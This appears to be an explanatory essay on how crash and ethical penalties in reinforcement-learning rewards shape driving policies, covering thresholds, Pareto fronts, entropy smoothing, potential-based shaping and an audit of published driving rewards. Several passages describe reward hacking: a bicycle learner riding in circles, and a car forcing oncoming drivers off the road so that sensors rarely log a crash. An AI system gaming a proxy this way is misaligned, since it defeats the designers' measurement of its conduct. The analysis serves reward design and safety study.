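# How Predictably Ethical and Safety Penalties Change What Reinforcement Learning Systems Do

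## What does a penalty add to a task reward, and what would it mean to predict the result?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A designer writes a rule that assigns numerical rewards to events, and a training procedure searches for behavior that maximizes the total. That behavior can be reckless. For example, a car rewarded for progress may earn the most by speeding. Designers therefore often add a penalty, a negative reward for crashing, speeding or whatever else they want to discourage. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, describe such penalty terms as current practice in research, and warn that designers can hardly anticipate at what point along its path a system will face the action that safety depends on.

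### One car on one road

A self-driving car is behind a tractor on a two-lane country road. Ten times a second, its software receives the car's speed and position, the gap to the tractor, and the distance to the next oncoming vehicle. Together, these make up the state. The software responds with an action, here a steering angle and an acceleration. The policy is the rule that leads from state to action, usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. A tenth of a second later, the software receives a new state and a reward, say one point for every ten metres of progress. An episode is the whole drive, up to the destination or a crash.

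The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. In practice most training procedures count later rewards for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The choice of γ strongly affects how much a future penalty counts. A crash five seconds ahead is 50 steps away, so its penalty keeps about 60 per cent of its size if γ is 0.99, but only about half of one per cent if γ is 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) treats the discount factor as a design decision, like the reward itself. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes how a poor choice of planning horizon could affect a car's driving. If the horizon is too short, the car may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. If it is too long,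 the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles away.

Training starts from a nearly random policy, normally in a simulator. The procedure records what the car did in each state and what return followed. From these records it estimates how much better or worse an action did than the policy's average from that state, a difference Murphy calls the action's advantage. It then shifts the policy slightly towards actions with a positive advantage and repeats the process many thousands of times. Because it can learn only from actions the car has taken, it has to include some that do not currently look best. The procedure represents a crash only as a state with a low reward.

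### A price, not a prohibition

The simplest way to add a penalty is to subtract it at every step:

total reward = task reward − penalty weight × harm

The task reward is the points given for progress. Harm is some measured quantity, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, or the number of kilometres per hour above the limit. The penalty weight is the number of points subtracted from the reward for each unit of harm. Because the return is a sum of rewards, a policy's expected return is its expected task return minus the penalty weight times its expected harm. A designer with several concerns subtracts a term for each, with its own weight. An optimal policy has the highest expected return under the resulting total reward.

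The training procedure receives only that total. A step that earns 2 points for progress and loses 5 for tailgating gives the same total, −3, as a step that loses 3 points for rolling backwards. A large enough task reward can therefore outweigh a penalty. Suppose that overtaking the tractor saves time worth 4 points and ends in a crash once in a thousand attempts, and that the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points. The expected penalty for overtaking is then 1 point, so the optimal policy overtakes and occasionally crashes, even though the penalty is applied exactly as written. A designer who wanted to rule crashes out has instead set how large a gain must be for the optimal policy to risk one. Near that threshold, a small change in the penalty's weight can switch the whole policy, as the next section explains.

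Only the relative sizes of the numbers in a reward matter, because multiplying them all by ten doesn't change how policies rank. The numbers are also easy to misread. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a simulated car 25 points for finishing its drive and deducts 10 for a collision with another vehicle, 15 for a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. A collision also ends the drive and forfeits the 25 points. Leaving aside discounting and the points for speed and progress, a car that hits a vehicle ends up 35 points short of a successful drive, and one that hits a pedestrian ends up 40 points short. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is therefore 50% larger than the penalty for hitting a vehicle, but the total loss is only a seventh larger. These figures also imply that a car that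 must either run off the road or hit another vehicle loses less by hitting the vehicle, which the designers may or may not have intended.

Some designers want something closer to a prohibition, and one way to get it is to end the episode at the violation. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) uses Craftax, a survival game, and deducts 10 points when, for instance, a character kills a harmless creature that would make an easy meal. Under the mildest of its three regimes, the game continues after the penalty. The middle regime ends the game at the fourth violation, and the strictest ends it at the first. Even the strictest regime imposes only a finite loss, which is 10 points plus whatever the character would have earned in the rest of the game. Those forgone earnings are large early in the game and shrink to almost nothing near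 the end.

A designer can also make the penalty enormous. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes deducting 100 points when a car deliberately swerves through a pedestrian to reduce casualties elsewhere. It labels this penalty Kantian, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may use a person merely as a means. According to the paper, the policy would never choose to swerve this way because 100 is large relative to any positive reward the car could achieve. But the car would benefit from swerving mainly by avoiding another penalty, and the same paper proposes a utilitarian penalty that grows with the expected number of people injured. Whether the prohibition holds therefore depends on the size of that penalty too. If it deducted 30 points per injured person and the swerve injured one person instead of five, the car would avoid losing 120 points and lose 100 for swerving.

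*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) claims that its punishments shape a system's behaviour regardless of their magnitude. But it treats the task and compliance with norms as two separate objectives, and one of its two methods combines them in a weighted sum. Only the product of the weight and the punishment matters in that sum, so halving the punishment and doubling the weight leaves the result unchanged. This method therefore still depends on how large the weighted punishment is relative to the task reward.

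### What the penalty attaches to

"Harm" in the formula can mean an outcome, conduct, or someone's judgment of conduct, and the choice affects both what the policy learns and how one could check it.

A penalty on outcomes applies to what the designer ultimately cares about, such as a crash or the number of people injured. Its drawback is that these outcomes are rare and come late. A car may drive for hours without a crash, and when one happens, training has to identify which of thousands of earlier actions caused it. Murphy calls this general problem sparse reward, where almost every step returns zero and the learner rarely gets feedback.

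Penalties on conduct, such as speeding, tailgating or jerky acceleration, give feedback much more often because they apply whether or not anyone is harmed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, are wary of such penalties. They surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used reward shaping, meaning rewards or penalties that hint at how to drive well but do not measure whether the drive went well. One of these publications penalised changing lanes. That may be a fair hint on an empty road, but it also discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. They advise measuring outcomes and letting the learner find how to achieve them, unless the designer has thought through a reason for an exception.

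A designer can give such hints without changing which policy is optimal by assigning every state a value Φ, called a potential, and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at each step. Over a whole episode these additions cancel out except for a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This guarantee is of little use to a designer who wants to discourage tailgating. A potential that is low at short distances would subtract reward when the car closed up on the vehicle in front and restore it when the car dropped back. Learning might go faster, but tailgating would carry no lasting penalty, so a designer who wants to change the optimal policy needs a penalty without this guarantee.

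Outcomes and conduct are not always easy to separate. Jerk is an aspect of conduct, but passengers also feel it, and Knox and colleagues include passenger experience and obeying the law among the things a driving reward may properly measure.

A penalty can also be a number assigned when a person, or a classifier trained on people's answers, judges an act to be wrong. *The Ethical Decision Head* has a term of this kind, produced by a model trained on human annotators' moral preferences. Designers then don't have to define inconsiderate driving in advance, but the penalty discourages only what the judge flags. If a classifier recognises dangerous overtaking only in daylight, a policy that overtakes dangerously at night is not penalised. The judgment is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants, and researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high proxy reward through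 unwanted conduct. Outcome and conduct penalties can be proxies too, if the sensors miss a collision or the speed limit on the map is out of date.

### What "ethical" adds to "safe"

Many papers use "ethical penalty" and "safety penalty" for the same subtraction. When "ethical" means something more, it is usually concern for people outside the vehicle. A system can keep its passengers safe by putting other people at risk, and Knox and colleagues list pedestrians, cyclists, residents and the wider society among those whose interests a driving reward should reflect. They also observe that leaving something out of a reward amounts to indifference towards it. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) uses a small driving task with such an omission. Seriously wounded cats lie in some of the lanes, and the reward function leaves them out, so an ethical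 correction has to account for them.

Fairness between road users becomes an issue when the penalty depends on who is harmed, as with the 10 and 15 points above. Someone has to decide how much risk to one person offsets risk to another, and Knox and colleagues expect the answer to vary by manufacturer and region.

The hardest thing to add to the formula is a duty, meaning an obligation that holds even when breaking it earns more reward. In the Craftax game, killing the creature earns more than sparing it because the designers chose dilemmas with that property, though the character can also get food by farming. A safety engineer penalizes running a red light as a stand-in for the crashes it causes. Someone who thinks drivers owe it to others to stop would consider the act itself wrong, even on an empty road. A penalty can express that view by attaching to the act, but it can't make the obligation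 unconditional if a large enough gain elsewhere in the sum can outweigh it.

### Three things one might want to predict

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate certain indicators of AI systems, such as performance or safety. It argues that, for many purposes, forecasting such an indicator makes more sense than forecasting complete behaviour. For the car, it would be useful to forecast the number of crashes per million kilometres or the share of time it spends tailgating, but rarely the angle of the wheel at a given instant. Even so, "will this penalty work as intended?" combines three questions that can have different answers.

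*What is the optimal policy for this reward?* A car approaches a traffic light as it turns amber. Stopping delays it by half a minute, while going through carries a small chance of a collision, and the reward deducts points for both delay and collisions. Given those figures, a person can work out by hand which choice earns more. For somewhat larger problems, a computer can do the same by a method called value iteration. It gives each state a value equal to the best sum of immediate reward and discounted value of what comes next, and repeats the calculation until the values settle. This requires a known model of the world, and Murphy notes that exact calculation becomes intractable when the state combines many separate quantities, as it does in traffic. An optimal policy still exists there, but designers may have no practical way to compute it. Two policies can also tie for the highest return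 even though one crashes more often, if it makes up the lost points by driving faster.

*Which policy will training produce?* Two cars learn to join a motorway with the same reward and the same software, and their training runs differ only in the seed, the random starting point. One happens to find a gap early and learns to merge. The other crashes several times at first and learns to wait at the end of the slip road. Even a correct calculation of the optimal policy would not have shown the designer which outcome to expect. Knox and colleagues discuss how a heavy collision penalty can leave a learner stuck in a policy of not moving, depending on how well the car already drives when the penalty takes effect. Murphy warns more generally that results in reinforcement learning vary so much between runs that valid conclusions are hard to draw. Lambert and colleagues explain that the policy's current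 parameters, its stored experience and its environment influence one another during training, and that a change in any of them alters what the system does later.

*How will the trained policy act in situations it did not meet in training?* A police officer at a junction may wave traffic through a red light. If no simulated officer ever did so, no reward in training settled what the car should do, however carefully the designer set the penalty for running red lights. Unless training continues on the road, the penalty no longer acts on the car. It helped set the network's weights during training, and the car's behaviour in new situations depends on how far the learned pattern carries over. Gilbert and colleagues ask how a designer could demonstrate control over a car's behaviour both on an ordinary four-lane highway and at a complicated intersection in Manhattan. Knox and colleagues worry about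 rewards that designers tune by trial and error in one setting and then use in others, where their effects are unknown. The policy can also create unfamiliar situations itself. If human drivers discover that the car always gives way, they may start cutting in front of it more often than any driver did in the simulator.

The same failure can come from any of the three. Suppose a designer adds a penalty for tailgating and the finished car still tailgates. The time saved may add more reward than the penalty subtracts, in which case tailgating earns the higher total and the designer has to change the reward. Keeping a proper distance may instead have earned more, but training never found that behavior, and a longer run or another seed might. Or the car may have kept its distance throughout training and now tailgates only in fog, which the simulator did not include. Raising the penalty weight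 is the natural response in all three cases, but it directly addresses only the first.

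## Why can a small change in a penalty change the whole policy?

Raising a penalty weight directly affects only the ranking of policies by expected return. A small example that leaves out the complications of training is enough to show how that ranking responds.

Suppose the designer of a self-driving car is comparing three policies for the rest of a drive when the car is behind a slow truck. The car can overtake, with an expected task return of 10 points and a crash probability of 0.01. It can wait behind the truck until the road widens, with an expected return of 7 points and a crash probability of 0.001. It can also pull over and stay parked, with a return of 0 points and no risk of a crash. If the penalty for a crash is c points, overtaking is worth 10 − 0.01c, waiting is worth 7 − 0.001c and parking is worth 0.

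Overtaking earns 3 more points than waiting but adds 0.009 to the probability of a crash, so the two tie when the crash penalty c is 3/0.009, or about 333. Below that the car does best to overtake, and above it to wait. The expected value of waiting falls to zero at c = 7,000, and above that the car does best to park.

| Crash penalty c | Overtake | Wait | Park | Best policy | Its crash probability |
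|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.00 | 6.90 | 0 | overtake | 0.01 |
| 300 | 7.00 | 6.70 | 0 | overtake | 0.01 |
| 367 | 6.33 | 6.63 | 0 | wait | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 0 | wait | 0.001 |
| 6,900 | −59.00 | 0.10 | 0 | wait | 0.001 |
| 7,100 | −61.00 | −0.10 | 0 | park | 0 |

Tripling the penalty from 100 to 300 doesn't change how the car drives, and neither does raising it nearly nineteenfold from 367 to 6,900. Between 300 and 367, however, the crash probability falls tenfold, and the entire drop happens at a single penalty value. A designer who tested 100, 200 and 300 would reasonably conclude that the penalty had no effect, while testing 300 and 367 would make the car seem extremely sensitive to it.

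The value of the best policy falls without jumping as c rises. It drops steadily from 10 at c = 0 to 6.67 at the first threshold, where overtaking and waiting are worth the same, then falls a tenth as fast. Plotted against c, it forms a chain of straight segments, and the slope of each is minus the crash probability of the best policy there. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) likewise describe the best achievable value as a piecewise linear, convex function of the weights in any problem where a designer uses a weighted sum of several objectives.

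Because of that shape, the designer can predict that raising c will never make the optimal policy crash more often. Suppose the best policy at the higher penalty crashed more often than the best policy at the lower one. Raising c would lower the first policy's score more than the second's. Since the first policy scored no better before the increase, it would score strictly worse afterwards and could not be the best. This argument covers only the harm that c multiplies. A car that waits spends longer close behind the truck, so if tailgating has no penalty of its own, a higher crash penalty can produce more of it.

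### A compromise that no penalty produces

A fourth policy for the car is to overtake only where the oncoming lane is clear for some distance. A designer might well want this policy, since it is safer than ordinary overtaking and quicker than waiting. It earns 8 points with a crash probability of 0.006, so it is worth 8 − 0.006c. It beats ordinary overtaking only if c is above 500 and beats waiting only if c is below 200, so no value of c makes it the best policy.

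A graph with crash probability on the horizontal axis and task return on the vertical axis shows why. Waiting is at (0.001, 7) and overtaking is at (0.01, 10). The straight line between them passes through 8.67 at a crash probability of 0.006, so the cautious overtaker, at 8, lies below it. The penalty c sets the slope of a second line, and the best policy is the first point this line touches as it is lowered from above. It always touches waiting or overtaking before any point below the line joining them, so cautious overtaking is never the best policy. If cautious overtaking had earned 9 points, it would have been above the joining line and would have been the best policy for every c between 250 and 400.

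All four policies belong to the frontier, often called the Pareto front, because no other policy does at least as well as any of them on both counts and better on one. Only overtaking, waiting and parking belong to the convex hull, which Roijers and colleagues define as the set of policies best for at least one weight. The term has a slightly different meaning in ordinary geometry. They give the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with some of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it keeps different clients happy. If the mixed site is poorer overall, it will not be the most profitable choice at any pair of mineral prices.

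This limit is general. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computing jobs for drones, proves that no weighted sum of returns can make a point strictly inside the convex hull the best choice, because for any weights some point on the boundary scores higher. Such points can arise from discrete choices, which are common in driving.

Designers often look for compromises by sweeping the weight, which means training one policy at each of a series of values and plotting the results. For the car, a sweep from 100 to 1,000 would produce two clusters of policies, with crash probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. Policies between them could still exist, but a finer sweep would not find them. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports an experiment in which 11 weight settings failed to recover the whole frontier of the test problem. A method that keeps a set of undominated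 options, instead of ranking options by one total, found most of it. The frontier's shape may not explain the whole shortfall, because the weighted methods also lost some solutions that they had found earlier in training.

However, *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a result that the set of achievable returns has no dips when it includes all stationary policies, which are rules that depend only on the current state and may choose at random. For example, a car that overtakes on five drives out of nine and waits on the other four has an average crash probability of 0.006 and an average task return of 8.67, which is higher than the return from cautious overtaking at the same risk. The dip therefore exists only for a designer who wants the car to behave the same way every time. But randomising doesn't make c a better control, because a fixed penalty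 cannot pick out the five-in-nine mixture. At c = 333⅓, every mixture of overtaking and waiting is worth exactly the same, and at any other c, always overtaking or always waiting is best. A limit on harm can pick out the mixture, as a later section explains.

One could also replace the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarization, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes this method. Suppose the ideal is 10 points and no crashes, and each unit of crash probability counts as 400 points. The largest shortfall is then 4 for overtaking, 3 for waiting, 10 for parking and 2.4 for cautious overtaking, so cautious overtaking scores best. The drawback is that standard training methods depend on adding up rewards over steps, and this score is not such a sum. Roijers and colleagues give a case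 where two steps together meet the ideal exactly and score 0, but their separate scores add up to about −3.

They also point out that setting a weight requires people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which is harder than choosing among real alternatives. A designer who saw all four policies listed with their times and crash rates could quickly pick the cautious overtaker, but no number of points assigned to a crash would lead to that policy.

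### Values have a limit on how far they move, and actions do not

The truck example has a single decision, but *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that the same contrast holds for long sequences of decisions. A small change in reward always has a limited effect on how much the best policy is worth, but there is no such limit on how much it can change what that policy does. The paper focuses mainly on language models, but its theorems apply to reinforcement learning in general.

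These results assume that the discount factor γ is less than 1, that the sets of states and actions are compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and that the reward and the probabilities of the next state vary continuously with the current state and action. The compactness and continuity conditions hold automatically in a model with finitely many states and actions. On a continuous road, a crash penalty can violate the continuity condition on the reward, because the reward can drop by c at the moment of contact. The limit on values doesn't really depend on that condition, since the argument for it works for any bounded reward.

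That argument is short. Let D be the largest change in the reward for any action in any state, and let M be the largest change this causes in the value of any action, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best continuation. The immediate reward changes by at most D. The best continuation changes by at most M, because if no option moves by more than M, the best of them can't either. So

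M ≤ D + γM, and therefore M ≤ D/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so if no reward changes by more than 0.1, no optimal value changes by more than 10. The factor is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999, because small reward changes add up over more steps when future rewards are discounted less.

Xu's result for actions depends on whether actions tie for best. If every state has a single best action, and this remains true for all rewards close to the current one, then the policy varies continuously with the reward. When the list of actions is finite, a small enough change in the reward therefore leaves the action in any given state unchanged. At a tie, even an arbitrarily small change can switch the action.

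The proof of the switch works backwards from values to rewards. It starts with a state where two actions tie for best and raises the value of only one of them by a tiny amount ε. Subtracting γ times the value of the best continuation from each action's value always gives a reward that produces these new values. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, which is less than 2ε, and it makes the raised action the only best one. A policy that had chosen between the two with equal probability now chooses the raised action every time. The proof shows that some tiny change will do this, though not necessarily every one. For example, a change that favours both tied actions equally leaves the tie in place.

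The size of the change in value is therefore almost no guide to the size of the change in behavior. In a task that never ends, adding 0.1 to every reward raises every value by 10, the most the bound allows, but changes no choices. Raising the car's crash penalty from 333 to 334 lowers the best value by only 0.004 but cuts the crash probability to a tenth. A designer who monitors only the return as the weights change would see nothing unusual when the car stops overtaking.

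The same bound also gives a weak guarantee of stability. If the best action leads the next best by some gap, it stays best as long as every reward changes by less than half the gap times (1 − γ). At c = 200, overtaking leads waiting by 1.2 points, so for γ = 0.99 the guarantee covers changes in reward below 0.006, or changes in c below 0.6. But c can rise by 133 before the best action changes. The guarantee is this weak because the general theorem has to allow for a change that recurs at every step, while the crash penalty here affects only one decision.

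The literature is less settled on how often a designer will meet a tie. Xu concludes that without unique best actions the relation between reward and policy is generally unstable. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, describe the same relation as mostly continuous with sparse jumps. Their example is a grid where the reward is c times the horizontal position. Any positive c sends the system right and any negative c sends it left, so a small change matters only at c = 0. They remark in passing that they have not seen worse-behaved cases in practice, but they did not measure this. The two accounts are compatible because Xu is thinking of language, where many next words are equally good and ties are common. The truck example looks more like the grid, with two jumps in an unlimited range of penalties.

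Real driving probably lies somewhere between. A car has thousands of different chances to overtake, each with its own threshold, which can make the overall response smoother. Suppose overtaking always gains 3 points but adds anything from 0.003 to 0.03 to the crash probability, depending on the gap in oncoming traffic. The thresholds then range from 1,000 down to 100. Raising c from 300 to 367 stops only the overtakes that add between about 0.008 and 0.01, so the total crash rate falls in many small steps as c rises. The whole policy changes at once only if many situations share nearly the same threshold, or if a single early choice, such as whether to set out at all, determines everything that follows.

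A tie can also help the designer. If two lanes are equally fast, a penalty of a hundredth of a point for driving in the one next to the cycle path is enough to move the optimal policy entirely into the other lane, without making the trip slower. The designer intends this sudden change. Xu calls such small additions tie-breakers and treats them as a legitimate tool.

### Smoothing the jump with randomness

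The jump comes from always taking the best action, however narrow its lead. Entropy regularization removes it by rewarding the policy for keeping its options open. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions: it is zero if the policy always does the same thing and highest if it picks every action equally often. The designer adds α times the entropy to the reward at each step, where α is a positive number called the temperature. The best policy under this new objective chooses action a with probability

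exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(b)/α),

where Q(a) is the value of the action, including any entropy bonuses still to come, and the sum runs over all the actions.

Of the three original policies, overtaking scores 0.3 points more than waiting at c = 300 and about 0.3 points less at c = 367. If we treat the choice among the policies as one decision, the odds of overtaking against waiting at c = 300 are exp(0.3), or 1.35 to 1, with a temperature of 1. With a temperature of 0.1, the same difference counts ten times as much, and the odds are about 20 to 1.

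| Chance that the car overtakes | c = 300 | c = 367 |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Temperature 1 | 57% | 42% |

Parking gets less than 0.1% throughout. At a temperature of 1, the expected crash probability falls from about 0.0062 to 0.0048 between the two penalties, whereas under the unregularized policy it would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

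Xu proves that this works in general. If no reward changes by more than D, the policy's probability of choosing any action in a given state changes by at most D/(2α(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.99, this limit is 50D at a temperature of α = 1 and 500D at α = 0.1, so the guarantee weakens as the policy gets closer to always choosing the best action. The bound can also be loose. In the truck example at temperature 1, it exceeds 100 per cent, and so rules nothing out, once c changes by more than 2, yet the actual shift was 15 percentage points when c changed by 67.

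The designer gives up the ability to make the car reliably choose the safer action. At c = 367 waiting is the better policy, yet a car with a temperature of 1 still overtakes on 42 per cent of its drives and crashes almost five times as often as one that always waits. To get overtaking below 1 per cent at that temperature, the designer would have to raise c to about 844, compared with just over 333 for the unregularized policy. Xu describes the drawback as a loss of optimality and decisiveness, and notes that a random policy gives some probability to flawed actions whenever the reward barely penalises them. Even small probabilities add up over many decisions. A car that makes ten decisions a second, each with a one in ten thousand chance of a dangerous swerve, will swerve about once every seventeen minutes.

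Designers can lower the temperature during training or switch off the randomness when the car goes into service. Either step brings back some or all of the sharp threshold. Even with the randomness, cautious overtaking is never the most likely choice at any penalty, because the formula ranks the options' probabilities in the same order as their values. If cautious overtaking is added to the options at a temperature of 1, its probability peaks at about a fifth.

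### Rewards that leave conduct alone

A crash penalty changes the policy because it lowers the value of overtaking more than the value of waiting. Some additions to a reward change the value of every option by the same amount, so they don't affect which option is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, only adding the potential-based term from the previous section, γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state), preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Any other addition can change which policies are optimal, unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

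Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the potential-based additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens between each later pair of neighboring brackets. This leaves −Φ(s₀), plus a final term that goes to zero in an endless task with a bounded Φ. Every policy that starts from s₀ loses the same Φ(s₀), so even suboptimal policies keep their order, as Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

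Klassen also recounts the best-known failure of an addition without this form. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a system to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In a simplified version, each step loses 1 point, each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back then earn 1 point in total, so with no discounting, repeating them forever earns more than reaching the goal. In the potential-based version, the step back also loses the 3 points, so each pair of steps loses 2 points in total.

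*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in tasks that end, the term left over at the end of the episode must not depend on what the system did, and that the usual way to ensure this is to set Φ to zero in every state where an episode can end. Suppose a designer instead sets Φ to −1,000 for a crashed car and to 0 everywhere else, and ends the episode at the crash. With γ = 0.99, the car loses 990 points when it crashes. This loss fits the formula, but it is an ordinary crash penalty and can change the optimal policy.

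If the episode instead continued with the wrecked car standing still, the formula would add 10 points at every later step, for a discounted total of 990. The guarantee holds because these points eventually cancel the whole penalty. A designer who wants a crash to carry a lasting penalty has to withhold the 990 points, which gives up the guarantee.

An addition without the potential form loses the guarantee, but it may still leave conduct unchanged in the designer's environment. *Robusta* (2021) restates the full theorem, whose second half establishes only that, for any such addition, there is at least one environment and task reward for which it makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal. For example, a crash penalty of 200 lacks the potential form, yet the car behind the truck still overtakes. So a designer can be certain of changing nothing, but there is no equally general way to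 change a policy by a chosen amount. That requires knowing the environment, and a little knowledge is not enough. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, under mild conditions, potential-based additions are still the only safe class even for a designer who knows which states can follow which.

Researchers have tried to widen the class. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews these attempts, including potentials that change over time and a 2015 method meant to convert any added reward into potential form. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can alter the optimal policy. They instead shrink the added reward to zero by the end of training. This is sensible for a hint, but once a penalty has faded to zero, the agent is left with the original task reward and eventually the original incentive to overtake.

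Potentials can speed up learning or make it steadier. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, adding a potential-based term produces the same updates as giving the learner different initial estimates of how good each action is. In tests on a simulated walking humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed, but training was much less sensitive to the scale of potential-based terms than to the scale of ordinary ones. This fits the theorem, since multiplying a potential by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while multiplying a crash penalty by ten can push it past a threshold where the optimal policy changes.

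### Can a designer simply calculate the thresholds?

One could still argue that a penalty's effect is predictable, because the policy changes abruptly but at a threshold we can calculate. Each threshold is the extra task return divided by the extra harm. Anyone who knows the gains and risks can work out the thresholds of 333 and 7,000, set c at 1,000, and expect the car to wait.

For problems small enough to write out in full, a designer can calculate the thresholds in advance. Roijers and colleagues survey methods that compute, before the weights are chosen, a set of policies containing a best one for every possible weighting. Their example is a public transport system that must trade travel time against pollution when the price of pollution credits changes daily. One large calculation in advance covers every price. A designer who had such a set for a car would know every threshold and how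 far any given penalty was from the nearest one.

The thresholds are hard to estimate because crash probabilities are small and take a lot of driving to measure. Suppose the designer runs 1,000 simulated overtakes with a true crash probability of 0.01. The expected number of crashes is 10, but 5 or 15 would not be unusual. Five crashes would put the estimated threshold at 750, and fifteen would put it at 214. The parking threshold is even harder to estimate. In 1,000 simulated drives behind the truck, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no crashes, which would lead the designer to estimate that no penalty, however large, would get the car to park. Two crashes would put the threshold at 3,500. These estimates also cover only risk in the simulator, which may differ from risk on the road.

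The discount factor γ also changes the thresholds. Suppose the crash comes 50 steps after the decision that causes it, as in the previous section's example, and the 10 and 7 points are already discounted. The first threshold then rises from 333 to about 550 with γ = 0.99, and to about 65,000 with γ = 0.9. An engineer who changes γ to make training more stable might not realize that this also changes the effect of the crash penalty.

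However, with a penalty of 1,000, waiting remains the best policy under all of these errors except the change to γ = 0.9. A rough estimate is enough here because waiting is best over a wide range of penalties, and that range is wide because the alternatives are so far apart. The version of cautious overtaking that earns 9 points at a crash probability of 0.006 is best only for penalties between 250 and 400. If its true crash probability is 0.0075, it falls below the line between waiting and overtaking, and no penalty makes it best. A designer who wants a fine compromise therefore needs much better estimates than one who only wants to rule out the worst behaviour.

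The number of policies is another obstacle. A car that distinguishes only 100 situations, with three possible actions in each, has 3¹⁰⁰ policies, a number with 48 digits. Value iteration can find the best one for a given c without listing them all, but it requires a known model of the world, which designers don't have for real traffic.

So the designer usually considers only the behaviours that came to mind, and the optimal policy may not be among them. Suppose the car can also pull out early and force oncoming drivers onto the verge. This gets it to its destination as quickly as ordinary overtaking does, which earns 10 points. Because the car rarely touches the other vehicles, its sensors record a crash with a probability of only 0.001. The policy is therefore worth 10 − 0.001c. It beats waiting by 3 points at every penalty and is the best policy for any c between 0 and 10,000, including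 1,000, the penalty that the designer had calculated would make the car wait.

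## How heavily must a crash be penalised before reckless driving stops paying?

The previous section used known crash risks to work out which penalties would change the best policy. One can also start from a published reward and work out how often a car may crash before it would score higher by staying parked. Knox and colleagues did this in their audit of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. The audit included every such publication they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily chose 10 for close study, all published between 2017 and 2020. Only one of the 10 fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they obtained the missing details of the other nine by writing to their authors.

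Five of the audit's eight checks expose faults in a reward: hints about how to drive that may change which policy is optimal, rankings of two drives that differ from people's, too much tolerance of risk, loopholes that trained policies exploit, and outcomes that the reward leaves out. The other three identify warning signs: counting one outcome twice, tuning the reward by trial and error, and describing the task incompletely.

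### A parked car against a certain crash

One check compares two hypothetical cases. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, since the tenth came from a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible. Seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

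For example, the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts collision damage multiplied by 0.00002. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for progress and 3 for gaining speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane and, if total damage is set at 1, 0.00002 points for the crash. It finishes with about 501 points, while a parked car scores 0.

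Another of the rewards, from 2020, penalises driving below a target speed. A car loses 50 points for a collision. On the audit's assumptions, with a target of 60 km/h, it loses about 10 points for each second it stands still, so waiting five seconds is penalised about as heavily as crashing. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a car stuck behind an obstacle might drive into it because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed the penalty for the collision.

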